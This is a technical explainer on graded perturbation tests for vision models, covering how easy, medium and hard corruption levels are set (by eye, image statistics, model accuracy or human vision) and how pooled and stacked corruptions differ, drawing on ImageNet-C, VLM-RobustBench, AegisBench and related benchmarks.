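# Easy, medium and hard perturbation tests for vision models: how they are built and what their scores mean

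## What a graded perturbation test is

A graded perturbation test measures how much a computer vision model's performance falls as its input images get worse in fixed steps. The tester takes images with known answers, uses a program to damage copies of them (by blur, noise, compression or rotation, for example), and runs the model on the originals and each set of damaged copies. The sets usually have labels such as easy, medium and hard, or low, mid and high. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture; the perception systems of self-driving cars; and vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image.

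A test might include a photograph of three bicycles, with the question "How many bicycles are there?" and the answer "three". A program blurs the photograph along a line, as if the camera had moved, and saves three copies, blurred over 5, 9 and 15 pixels. The original belongs to the clean set. Motion blur is the perturbation, a programmed change to an image (many papers write "corruption" or "distortion"), and the number of pixels is its intensity. The designer labels the three copies easy, medium and hard before running any model under test. Each label is called a level and stands for a fixed intensity.

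One photograph yields only a right or a wrong answer, so the tester repeats the procedure over hundreds of images and computes accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. For a perturbation *A* at level *s*, the accuracy drop is

accuracy drop (*A*, *s*) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on the same images after *A* at level *s*

in percentage points. The three blur lengths above come from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of vision-language models. Three models of the InternVL3.5 family averaged 87.3% there on the clean images of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Motion blur cost them 0.74 points at the lowest level, 3.05 at the middle one and 7.31 at the highest, which leaves accuracies of about 86.6%, 84.3% and 80.0%.

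Difficulty is this measured fall, and it depends on both the model and the set of images. The designer chooses the level of a perturbation but has to run the test to find out how difficult it is. At the same high level of shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), the Gemma 3 model in the test lost 12.9 points, while the Qwen3-VL models lost 5.1 on average.

Without a clean set, a test can't measure how much a model's score drops on degraded images, and a low score may simply mean that the model was poor to begin with. *CLEAR* (2026) criticizes R-Bench, an earlier test for vision-language models, for supplying fixed, already degraded images with no clean counterparts. But *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the test, describes collecting each image before and after distortion and scoring models on both. *CLEAR* uses a part of the test named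 R-Bench-Dis, and the criticism may apply better to that part than to the whole.

### Why designers distort existing images

Most designers start from existing pictures rather than, say, going out to photograph foggy streets. The first reason is that existing pictures already have labels. If a picture shows three bicycles, so does its blurred copy, and nobody has to label it again. This works best for questions about what an image contains. If the answer is a location in the image, changing the geometry can move it. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test built around robots' surroundings, reuses location answers only when the edited image still lines up with the original pixel by pixel, and otherwise marks the target region again.

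Distorting a copy of an image also makes it easier to identify the cause of a failure. A street photographed on a foggy day differs from the same street on a clear day in its light, its traffic and perhaps the position of the camera, and any of these could explain a wrong answer. When a program adds fog to a copy of the clear photograph, only the fog changes. Wu and colleagues note that physical difficulties such as glare, clutter and occlusion often occur together in real scenes, and they edit ordinary images to create the difficulties that are rare or hard to isolate.

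The third advantage is that every model sees the same images. Many perturbations have a random part, such as the position of each speck of noise, so two models tested on different random draws would take slightly different tests. Saxena and colleagues prevent this by using each image's position in the dataset to compute the random generator's starting number. The pattern of specks then varies from photograph to photograph but is the same for every model. They also keep the question text and answer format constant, so that only the image varies.

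Some real degraded images have clean partners. For part of their test, Li and colleagues photographed a scene in good conditions, then changed the surroundings or the camera settings and photographed it again. They describe this as harder than applying a distortion to a finished image, and it is not easy to do for dozens of perturbations at several strengths each.

### ImageNet-C

The design goes back to ImageNet-C, a dataset for testing image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Earlier studies had shown that simple perturbations could make networks fail, but each used only a few. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding impulse noise to images, and Dodge and Karam found that people were more robust than networks to Gaussian noise and blur.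 Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common dataset that would stop researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only favorable results.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" applies 15 perturbation types to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, which gives 75 settings. Where possible, the perturbation also varies within a severity, so that each foggy image has its own fog. The severities run from barely noticeable damage to damage that nearly destroys the picture. The range is deliberately wide because a type can be harmless at one strength and ruinous at another, which a test at a single strength would miss.

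ImageNet-C measures something different from the better-known work on adversarial examples, in which an attacker searches for a small change that fools one particular model. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over a set *C* of perturbations that nobody has tailored to the model:

E<sub>*c*∼*C*</sub> [ P( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* ) ]

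Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes *δ* smaller than some budget *b*:

min<sub>‖*δ*‖<*b*</sub> P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* )

A graded perturbation test estimates the first quantity, level by level. A good score on it gives no guarantee against an attacker.

The average means little unless the perturbations are new to the model. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 settings. In the 2019 version, they still tell researchers not to train on the test's images, but they only discourage training on its perturbation types and ask researchers who do so to declare it. They allow training on other distortions, and the use of ordinary techniques such as cropping and mirroring. The dataset includes four extra perturbation types so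 that researchers can tune a method without using the 15 in the test.

The early results showed why the clean score matters. AlexNet, the 2012 baseline network, misclassified 43.5% of clean images, while the later ResNet-50 misclassified only 23.9%. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on the damaged images. But the extra errors that damage caused, averaged over the 15 types, came to 105% of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy to blur, noise and other damage as the older network did.

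### From five levels to three

Later designers kept the method, but some changed the number of levels. *RoboBEV* (2023), a test for driving systems that build a map of their surroundings from several cameras, has eight perturbations at three levels named easy, moderate and hard. R-Bench has 33 types at low, mid and high levels. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) reports results at two intensities, light and heavy. Goyal et al. still use five levels in *DistortBench*, which has 27 types and tests whether vision-language models can recognise a distortion and its severity. There is no standard number of levels or standard set of names for them.

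VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, is among the largest three-level designs. It has 42 perturbation types, each applied at low, mid and high strength. Many come from ImageNet-C with newly chosen strengths, and others are additions such as rotation, blocked-out regions, watermarks and overlaid text. Another seven transforms, including turning the image upside down and inverting its colours, are either on or off. That makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings for each pair of model and dataset.

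*VLM-RobustBench* uses two datasets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible in the image, while MMMU-Pro questions are university-style problems, from science to the humanities, with ten answer options. To see how much the image matters, Saxena and colleagues also ran every model with the image removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so damaging the image can lower accuracy much less on MMMU-Pro. The March version of the paper covers 11 openly available models from four families, nine of them in the main comparison. The later conference version covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with the same 133 settings.

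Using three levels mainly limits the amount of computation. Including the clean and no-image runs, each model goes through each dataset 135 times. The test uses 869 MMBench questions and 532 from MMMU-Pro, so one model has to produce about 189,000 answers. Five levels would have raised that to about 307,000. Saxena and colleagues saved more computation by keeping only a fifth of each dataset, to make the full sweep practical. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025) cut its questions to 8.4% of the full set, which shortened the evaluation of a DeepSeek model on eight graphics cards from 75 hours to 6.3.

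What a designer gives up is the shape of the curve. The InternVL3.5 models' accuracy drops on MMBench, in percentage points, show how different the shapes can be:

| Perturbation | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.74 | 3.05 | 7.31 |
| Upsampling (enlarging by interpolation) | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |
| Pixelation | 0.55 | 1.60 | 12.97 |
| Glass blur (a view through frosted glass) | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |

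Pixelation barely lowers accuracy up to the middle level, then lowers it by more than 11 points at the high level. These scores don't show whether accuracy falls steadily between the two levels or holds for most of that range and then drops sharply. Anyone deciding how coarse a camera image can get before the model becomes unusable needs measurements in between. *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of tests for models that combine several kinds of input, comes closer by measuring performance over a range of noise levels from 0 to 1 and using the results to compute how fast accuracy falls.

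The meaning of the three levels also depends on the strengths the designer chooses. *RoboBEV* kept its levels below the strengths at which performance drops a long way, on the grounds that very large drops would make the conclusions unreliable. ImageNet-C does not limit its top level in this way. "Hard" in RoboBEV and severity five in ImageNet-C are each simply the highest level on their own scale.

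### Strength and number

The tests described so far vary only the strength of a single perturbation. A designer can also vary the number of perturbations applied to each image. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating vision-language models, applies methods from five categories to an image one after another and chooses the severity of each at random. For example, it might add noise to a photograph, then blur it, then add snow.

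You can't tell from the labels whether the designer varied the strength of the perturbations, their number, or both. An easy set might apply one mild blur to each image, while the hard set applies one strong blur or combines three mild perturbations. If the hard set combines three strong ones, both strength and number have changed, and the drop in score from easy to hard can't be divided between them. VLM-RobustBench applies one perturbation per image throughout. ImageNet-C nearly does the same, but its images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression.

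### What the labels invite readers to conclude

Readers tend to interpret "easy" and "hard" as they would in an exam. They see failing the easy set as worse than failing only the hard set, and they take a good score on the hard set as a sign that a model is ready for bad conditions. Papers often arrange their results in a way that encourages this reading. For instance, *Robust-U1* (2026), which trains a model to restore damaged images before answering, reports its R-Bench scores in columns from low to high. These conclusions may well be right in a given case, but only if all of the following hold.

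1. Levels order difficulty. A higher level of a perturbation has to cost the model more accuracy than a lower one. Motion blur in the table above behaves like this. Glass blur runs the other way, with the largest drop at the lowest level.

2. Levels match across types. If a report pools its perturbations, low blur and low noise should be about equally hard, and both should be easier than high anything. Hendrycks and Dietterich already observed that fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. In VLM-RobustBench the mismatch is large: glass blur at its low level costs nine models 8.1 points on average on MMBench, and darkening the image at its high level costs them 1.6.

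3. The correct answer survives. Nobody can count bicycles that have dissolved into grey, and a model should not lose credit for failing to. Li and colleagues define their high level as damage severe enough to mislead people, for example about the number of people in a picture. Their low level is a difference that a viewer can just notice. A failure at high may then show only that the model has the same limits as a human observer, whereas a failure at low is much harder to excuse.

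4. The model has not trained on the test's perturbations. Otherwise a small drop may reflect practice with one kind of blur, and Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that researchers would overestimate robustness as a result. The question comes up in current work, because some methods, *Robust-U1* among them, use corrupted images in training on purpose.

5. The result carries over to real images. Wu and colleagues argue that noise, pixelation and programmed blur reflect only part of what a robot meets, such as a transparent cup, a glossy reflection or a half-hidden tool. Hendrycks and Dietterich did choose perturbations that are common in natural images. That makes the types relevant, but it does not establish that a program's fog affects a model in the same way as real fog.

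## How the strength of each level is set

Designers choose how strong the easy, medium and hard levels are in four main ways: by looking at the images, measuring a property of them, running a model on them, or using human vision as the standard. Many tests combine these methods. Each method sets the strength of one perturbation at a time, so a test that applies several perturbations together needs a separate decision about their overall strength.

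### By eye or convention

The simplest method requires only some sample images and a person to look at them. The designer tries several settings and keeps a mild one, a strong one and one in between. Eight of the 42 rows that Saxena and colleagues use in VLM-RobustBench look like this:

| Perturbation | What the number means | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | radius in pixels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
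| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, on a normalised brightness scale | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | scale (lower is noisier) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| JPEG compression | quality factor (lower is worse) | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation | degrees | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Brightness reduction | factor (lower is darker) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Downsampling | scale (lower is smaller) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Text overlay | font size in pixels | 24 | 48 | 72 |

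Saxena and colleagues wrote what they call "monotonic, visually ordered" schedules for the perturbations added with vision-language models in mind. Their appendix lists the values but gives no rule for deriving them.

A schedule like this orders the settings of one perturbation by strength. For example, a blur radius of 2.5 pixels removes more detail than a radius of 1.5. But the table does not ensure that "mid" blur (1.5 pixels) is as strong as "mid" rotation (15 degrees), because pixels and degrees have no common scale. The designer could have set mid rotation to 10 or 20 degrees, and the row would still run from mild to strong.

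Gaussian noise and shot noise can both be measured by their standard deviation, and by that measure the same label doesn't mean the same strength. Programs usually make shot noise by drawing a random count for each pixel, with a mean of brightness *x* times scale *c*, and dividing the count by *c*, which gives a standard deviation of √(*x*/*c*). For a mid-grey pixel (*x* = 0.5), the three scales in the table give about 0.14, 0.22 and 0.32. If VLM-RobustBench uses this formula, its low shot noise is stronger on mid-grey areas than its high Gaussian noise.

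The order can also fail for a particular picture. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that the same increase in brightness makes objects harder to see in an already bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one.

Some designers put every perturbation on one numerical scale. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a set of distorted driving videos, gives all 12 perturbation types the same five severity values: 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. This is less rigorous than it looks, because someone still has to decide what fog density or blur length corresponds to 0.35. Aher also calculates a "sensor health" index from the severity value and a weight for each type. The index therefore has to fall from level to level for all 12 types, though Aher takes this as confirmation that it is well ordered.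 When a model estimated the index from the video frames instead, its estimates fell steadily for only six of the 12 types.

Units that have a meaning outside the test are more useful. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a test for models that count people in crowds, uses the controls of real equipment where possible. Its low-light levels multiply the exposure by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and its compression levels are H.264 video encoder settings of 30, 35 and 40. An engineer who knows a camera's encoder setting can find the nearest compression level. Hasan and Peng state that the levels rank intensity within one perturbation but aren't matched for difficulty across perturbations.

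### By a measured property of the image

A designer can also compute a number from the distorted images and require it to change from one level to the next. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a student preprint with public code, does this for detectors that search drone photographs for missing people. It uses nine perturbations, such as smoke, glare and low light, at three severities each.

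For each perturbation, Vinaykumar and Kamasani declare a statistic and the direction in which it has to move. Motion blur has to lower edge strength, haze has to lower contrast, and low light has to lower mean brightness. A program then distorts the same 20 randomly chosen photographs at every severity, measures the statistic *T* on each, and compares the averages. For a statistic that should fall, the condition is

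mean *T* (severity 1) > mean *T* (severity 2) > mean *T* (severity 3)

Edge strength under motion blur passes, with averages of 0.0764 at easy, 0.0572 at medium and 0.0472 at hard. Anyone with the code can test this claim and could find it false, unlike a judgement by eye. The claim covers only the average of the 20 photographs. Because the perturbations have random parts, edge strength in a single photograph can rise from one level to the next.

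The low-light levels are also physical quantities. The program converts the stored pixel values to approximate light intensities, multiplies them by 0.33, 0.13 or 0.045, adds sensor noise and converts the result back. Photographers count such losses in stops, where one stop halves the light:

stops lost = −log<sub>2</sub>(multiplier)

The three severities therefore reduce the exposure by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the strongest as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness. A drone operator who knows how much light the camera is missing can compare a flight's lighting with this scale, which would not be possible with only the labels "low, mid, high".

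The check does not determine how far apart the levels should be. Measured in stops, the two steps between the low-light severities are nearly equal, at 1.34 and 1.53. Measured in mean brightness, the declared statistic, the second step is less than half the first (0.036 against 0.082). The steps are even less equal for sun glare on water, where the statistic is the share of pixels at full brightness. It is 1.2% at easy, 1.8% at medium and 19.0% at hard. The levels are in the right order, so the perturbation passes, but by this measure medium is almost the same as easy and hard is about ten times as strong as medium.

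Vinaykumar and Kamasani defined the rain levels by the program's settings and inspected the results by eye. The three levels have 120, 350 and 800 streaks per megapixel, with longer streaks and a thicker blurred veil behind them each time. They didn't use an image statistic because they know of no formula that measures the density of streaks. The obvious substitute, edge strength, could rise, fall or stay the same in heavier rain, because the streaks add edges and the veil removes them.

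Equal statistics don't make two perturbations equally hard, either. Smoke and dust in *AegisBench* reach almost the same contrast, but the detectors perform much worse on dust. The most general statistic, the distance between the original and distorted pixel values, has a similar weakness, because the same amount of change can do very different amounts of harm depending on where in the image it falls. In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues generated noisy and blurred images whose average pixel distance roughly matched each severity of CIFAR-10-C, a small-image relative of ImageNet-C. They accepted sets within 25% of the target, and their blurred images often fell far below that. Their program placed the distortion on the patches where a classifier was most sensitive. This blur nearly always reduced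 the tested models' accuracy at least as much as CIFAR-10-C's blur did, and sometimes more than twice as much.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose levels that run from mild to severe without fitting them to measurements from real disasters. Hasan and Peng instead tied their rain and snow levels to real photographs. They compared bad-weather photographs with clear ones and kept the statistics that distinguished the two: contrast and colour saturation for rain, brightness and saturation for snow. They then required every synthetic level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real bad-weather photographs on these statistics. This keeps "high" snow from being whiter than nearly any snow in the collection. Hasan and Peng add that the check covers only appearance and does not establish that models would rank the same way in real weather.

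### By a model's accuracy

If the labels are supposed to describe difficulty, it seems natural to use a model to set them. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) did this for one end of each range. They trained their reference model, a small image classifier called ResNet-18, on undistorted ImageNet images of five groups of animals. It classified 83% of clean images correctly.

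The test designers start with a very small perturbation and gradually increase its intensity, running the network on distorted images at intervals. The lower bound is the intensity at which the network's accuracy starts to fall. The upper bound is the intensity at which the picture becomes visually disturbing to people, which is judged by eye and doesn't depend on the network. For square masks that hide part of the picture, the range runs from 5% to 15% of the image size.

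Laugros and colleagues also chose which perturbations to include by how much each one lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18. They dropped JPEG compression because the network retained more than 97% of its clean accuracy under it, and included Gaussian noise, under which it retained 81%. This saves computation by leaving out perturbations that have little effect on the ResNet-18, but some of them may still lower another model's accuracy substantially.

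*SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal representations of image models, similarly combines a model and human judgement to choose among ImageNet-C's existing levels. It uses severity 4 of Gaussian and shot noise, where CLIP (a model that matches images with text) and other models consistently lost accuracy. It leaves out severity 5 because the noise often hides the object.

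Neither procedure produces three levels. To get them, a designer could fix the drops in advance, say 5, 15 and 30 points, and look for the intensities that cause them. This takes a reference model and its measured drops at several intensities. Suppose that intensity *s*<sub>a</sub> causes a drop *D*<sub>a</sub> below the target *d*, and the next intensity *s*<sub>b</sub> causes a drop *D*<sub>b</sub> above it. A straight line between the two gives

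*s* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + (*s*<sub>b</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>) × (*d* − *D*<sub>a</sub>) / (*D*<sub>b</sub> − *D*<sub>a</sub>)

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results supply real numbers for an example. They ran three detectors on SARD, a set of frames from drone video, with motion blur of three lengths. The score is recall, the share of the people in the pictures that a detector finds. These are the drops in recall from the clean images, in percentage points:

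| Blur length (pixels) | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 | 9.9 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 10.88 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| 16.00 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 55.9 |

With YOLOv11 as the reference model, a 15-point drop lies between the first two rows. The formula gives 5.76 + 5.12 × (15 − 9.9) / (27.8 − 9.9), or about 7.2 pixels. The same calculation for every target and detector gives these blur lengths:

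| Target drop | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 5 points | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Medium: 15 points | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Hard: 30 points | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

The strength of easy blur is nearly the same whichever detector is used to set the levels, but the strength of hard blur differs. With levels based on YOLOv11, RT-DETR loses about 42 points on the hard set instead of the intended 30, while with levels based on RT-DETR, YOLOv11 loses only about 22. The choice of reference detector matters even more for other perturbations. At the middle severity of *AegisBench*'s firelight tint, Faster R-CNN loses 27.5 points on SARD and YOLOv11 loses 58.1, so the same tint falls just short of hard if Faster R-CNN is the reference and is far beyond hard if YOLOv11 is.

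Unlike a table of parameters, this method makes "mid" blur and "mid" rotation equal in a definite sense, because each lowers the reference model's score by 15 points on the designer's images. The results have to exclude the reference model, since the designer fixed its drops in advance. A different set of images could change the levels, even with the same reference model.

The procedure needs a curve that rises with intensity and reaches the targets. Glass blur in VLM-RobustBench fails the first requirement for the InternVL3.5 models, whose drop shrinks as the blur gets stronger. JPEG compression fails the second. Across nine models, compression at the high level (quality 20) turned between 0.8% and 4.3% of MMBench questions from right to wrong, so none lost as much as 5 points. A designer who wanted a 30-point drop would have to compress the images much further. The easy blur lengths above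 are the least certain, because nobody measured recall between zero and 5.76 pixels and the curve there may not be straight.

### By human vision

People can take the place of the reference model, either directly or through a formula that predicts how an image looks to them. Shen and colleagues used both. Their formula starts from visual information fidelity (VIF), an established measure of image quality. VIF compares a distorted image with its original and estimates the fraction of the visual information that a viewer could still extract. They define the visual change between an original *x* and its distorted copy *x*′ as

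Δ<sub>v</sub>(*x*, *x*′) = max(0, 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′))

A value of 0 means no loss of quality, and 1 means no visual information remains. In one example, a trace of frost gives 0.005, and two heavier coatings give 0.71 and 0.96.

Instead of using fixed levels, they then make 50,000 distorted images for each perturbation, drawing the setting at random from its full range, and compute the visual change of each image. They sort the images into 40 equal bins by visual change, compute a model's accuracy in each bin, and fit a smooth curve that can only fall as the change increases. The area under the curve is the model's average accuracy over the whole range of visual change, from 0 to 1.

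A designer who still wants three levels could choose three values of visual change, such as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and search for the setting that produces each value in each photograph. The estimated loss of information at each level would then be the same for every photograph, even though the setting varied, which deals with the problem of the bright and dark photographs.

Measured this way, fixed levels leave large gaps. ImageNet-C's five severities of motion blur cover only 33% of the range of visual change, and its Gaussian noise covers 44%, with almost nothing below 0.5. These gaps can change how models compare. Under Gaussian noise, one of two related networks had higher accuracy than the other on ImageNet-C but lower average accuracy over the full range. Sampling a parameter evenly doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. Shen and colleagues' own shot-noise images covered only 59% of the range,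 because the noise grows exponentially with the parameter and evenly spaced values miss the slight damage.

The direct comparison used 7,718 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on distorted images. As visual change increased, people's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and quickly after it.

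Four kinds of noise produced human curves that were statistically indistinguishable, and so did five kinds of blur. Other perturbations had different turning points, so frost and noise with the same visual change according to the formula may not be equally hard for people. A designer who wants levels of equal human difficulty has to measure human accuracy. Shen and colleagues estimate that a full experiment, with 2,000 images and five participants for each, takes about 5.55 hours. They suggest first running a test of about five minutes to see whether people can tell two perturbations apart, and reusing the results if people can't.

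Levels that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. People coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but most networks came closer to human performance, or further exceeded it, under uniform noise. The formula also can't be used to compare blur with rotation, because VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, not geometry. One could in principle compare them by human accuracy, but Shen and colleagues tested no geometric perturbations.

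### Image size and preprocessing

The same setting can distort images of different sizes by different amounts. A 15-pixel blur covers 5% of the width of an image 300 pixels wide, but only 0.5% of one 3,000 pixels wide. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tried to prevent this by scaling every length to the size of the image. Their strongest motion blur is 25 pixels for every 1,000 pixels of the longer side. That is 100 pixels on HERIDAL, a set of 4,000 × 3,000 aerial photographs, and 16 pixels on SARD, whose images are 640 × 640.

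The people in the two sets don't scale in the same way. Most of them fall in the same size band, with a box area between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. A 100-pixel smear is longer than the side of the largest square in that band, and a 16-pixel smear is half the side of the smallest. The mildest blur on HERIDAL, at 36 pixels, is already more than twice as long as the strongest on SARD. The recall figures follow the pixels rather than the labels:

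| Motion blur | Length (pixels) | Recall of the three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, severity 1 | 36 | 0.3% to 10.7% |
| SARD, severity 3 | 16 | 32.9% to 47.8% |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against concluding from HERIDAL, whose drones flew higher, that blur does more harm in photographs from high altitude. They have not tested blur set relative to the size of the people, which would separate the two explanations.

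Hasan and Peng set the length of motion blur in crowd photographs to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 of the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each image. The strongest blur is 4.3 pixels long at the median spacing in ShanghaiTech A, a set of dense crowd photographs, and 8.3 pixels long at the median spacing in the sparser ShanghaiTech B. This method requires someone to have marked every head, and spacing is only a stand-in for head size. In a thin crowd far from the camera, the heads are small but far apart, so the blur may be long compared with a head.

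The model's own preprocessing changes the intensity again. Most models resize an image before analysing it, and shrinking reduces noise. Suppose a model shrinks a picture from 1,344 pixels wide to 336 by averaging. Each new pixel is the mean of 16 old ones, so if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its standard deviation falls by a factor of √16 = 4. VLM-RobustBench's high Gaussian noise of 0.10 would reach the network as 0.025, close to the low setting of 0.02. A model that accepts the picture at full size would receive all of the noise, so the same setting would test the two models at different strengths.

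Resizing affects blur differently. It shortens the smear and the object by the same factor, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same. But a 5-pixel blur is only 1.25 pixels long after a fourfold reduction, and resizing would have removed much of the detail the blur removed anyway.

The detectors in *AegisBench* receive identical files but resize them differently. YOLOv11 and RT-DETR enlarge the SARD frames from 640 to 1,024 pixels, while Faster R-CNN enlarges them to 800. The 16-pixel blur therefore becomes about 26 pixels long in YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, and 20 in Faster R-CNN.

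A designer can avoid such differences by resizing the images first and distorting them at the network's input size. This suits a comparison of networks. For a camera system, it makes more sense to distort the full-size image and let each model resize it, because real blur and noise also arise before resizing, and a model whose resizing reduces noise has the same advantage in use. Either way, a level given in pixels means little without the image size. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting the image size and the typical target size with any result for blur or rain. Their SARD images come from a copy already resized to 640 × 640, and they note that reproducing the results requires that same copy.

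## Applying perturbations one at a time, pooled or stacked

After setting the intensities, a designer must decide which perturbations each image receives. A single-type test gives every image the same perturbation at the same level. A pooled test gives each image one perturbation picked at random from several types, so one photograph may be blurry and the next noisy. A stacked mixture applies several perturbations to every image, one after another. All three designs can use the same programs for blur, noise and compression, but their scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

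### Three sampling procedures

Suppose a designer has 600 photographs with questions and answers, 42 perturbation types, and three intensities for each type. Each procedure uses a seed, the number that initializes a random generator, so anyone with the code can rebuild the same test images.

A single-type test takes four steps:

1. Choose one type, such as Gaussian noise, and a seed, such as 2026.
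2. For each photograph, compute a separate seed from 2026, the file name and the name of the perturbation. Adding or removing a photograph then leaves the others unchanged.
3. Apply the easy intensity and save the copy. Restart the generator from the photograph's seed before applying the medium and hard intensities, so that the specks keep their pattern and only their strength changes.
4. Run the model on the originals and all three sets of copies, then repeat the procedure for the next type.

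This produces 126 sets of 600 images, or 75,600 images in all, and a separate accuracy drop for every type and level. Separate results can reveal differences even between similar perturbations. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise does so only from severity 4. Hasan and Peng tested crowd-counting models on 23 types separately. The mean relative degradation from far-field defocus, a blur of the distant part of the scene, rose from 17.71% at the lowest level to 181.89% at the highest, while the degradation from several other types changed much less.

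The test designer decides what counts as one type of perturbation. Hasan and Peng's "fixed-pattern sensor noise", for example, combines column noise, row noise, noise over time and a share of stuck pixels, and all four settings rise sixfold from the lowest level to the highest. Testing this type alone measures the joint effect of the four components but can't show how much each contributes. It also can't show what happens when noise and blur occur together.

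A pooled test needs far fewer images:

1. Write a list of 600 entries in which each of the 42 types appears 14 or 15 times, and shuffle it with the seed.
2. Give each photograph the type at its place in the list, and save the assignment.
3. Apply that type at the easy, medium and hard intensities. The photograph keeps its type throughout, so the three sets differ only in strength.
4. Run the model on the originals and the three sets.

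The designer could instead draw a type independently for each photograph, but then some types would typically appear about seven times and others more than 20.

The pooled procedure produces 1,800 distorted images instead of 75,600 and estimates the average over types that defines corruption robustness. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) computes such an average by applying 19 corruptions at five severities to every test image. The pooled test applies only one type to each image, so each type gets 14 or 15 images, too few to assess any one type reliably.

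For a stacked mixture, the designer also needs rules for number and order:

1. Sort the types into groups, such as blurs, noises and compression methods.
2. For each photograph, use its seed to draw a number of perturbations *k*, for example from 1 to 5.
3. Draw *k* different groups, then one type from each. This keeps an image from receiving three kinds of blur.
4. Shuffle the *k* types into an order.
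5. Set the strength of each, either at a fixed intensity for the level or by a separate draw.
6. Apply them in order, each to the output of the one before, and save the types, order, strengths and seeds.

For an image *x*, perturbations *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*k*</sub> and strengths *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, the result is

*x*′ = *p*<sub>*k*</sub>( … *p*<sub>2</sub>( *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *s*<sub>1</sub>), *s*<sub>2</sub> ) … , *s*<sub>*k*</sub> )

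Stacked perturbations most closely resemble the changes to a picture that people have cropped, resized and compressed several times. But if the model gets a stacked image wrong, the designer can't tell from the score which perturbation was responsible, or whether any of them would have caused the error alone.

### What "mixture" can mean

Papers use "mixture" for several of these designs and for others. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, study classifiers that must recognise known classes and detect images from classes they have never seen. They compare 11 ways of altering images, most of them common in training, at low, moderate and high levels and at a "mixture level".

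For most of the 11 methods, the mixture level means one type of perturbation at a random strength. With Gaussian noise, the program draws a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5. With flips, it applies a horizontal flip and a vertical flip, each with probability 0.5. If the two draws are independent, a quarter of the images receive both flips and a quarter receive neither. The method called MixUp blends two different images into one, which is unrelated to the mixture level.

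"Mixed corruptions" could mean random strengths of one type, different types on different images, or several types on the same image. A reader needs to know how many perturbations each image received and whether their strengths were fixed.

### The NTIRE 2026 and REALIS pipelines

Two recent tests of detectors for AI-generated images use stacked mixtures of perturbations. Such detectors often have to judge pictures that people have already cropped, resized or compressed.

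*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The organisers' program applies 1 to 5 randomly chosen distortions to an image in sequence, each from a different group, and independently picks one of several magnitudes for each. Real and generated images go through the same pipeline, so the distortions don't indicate which images are generated.

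The program distorts half of the images in the validation and test sets. The main score is the ROC AUC on the distorted half. ROC AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

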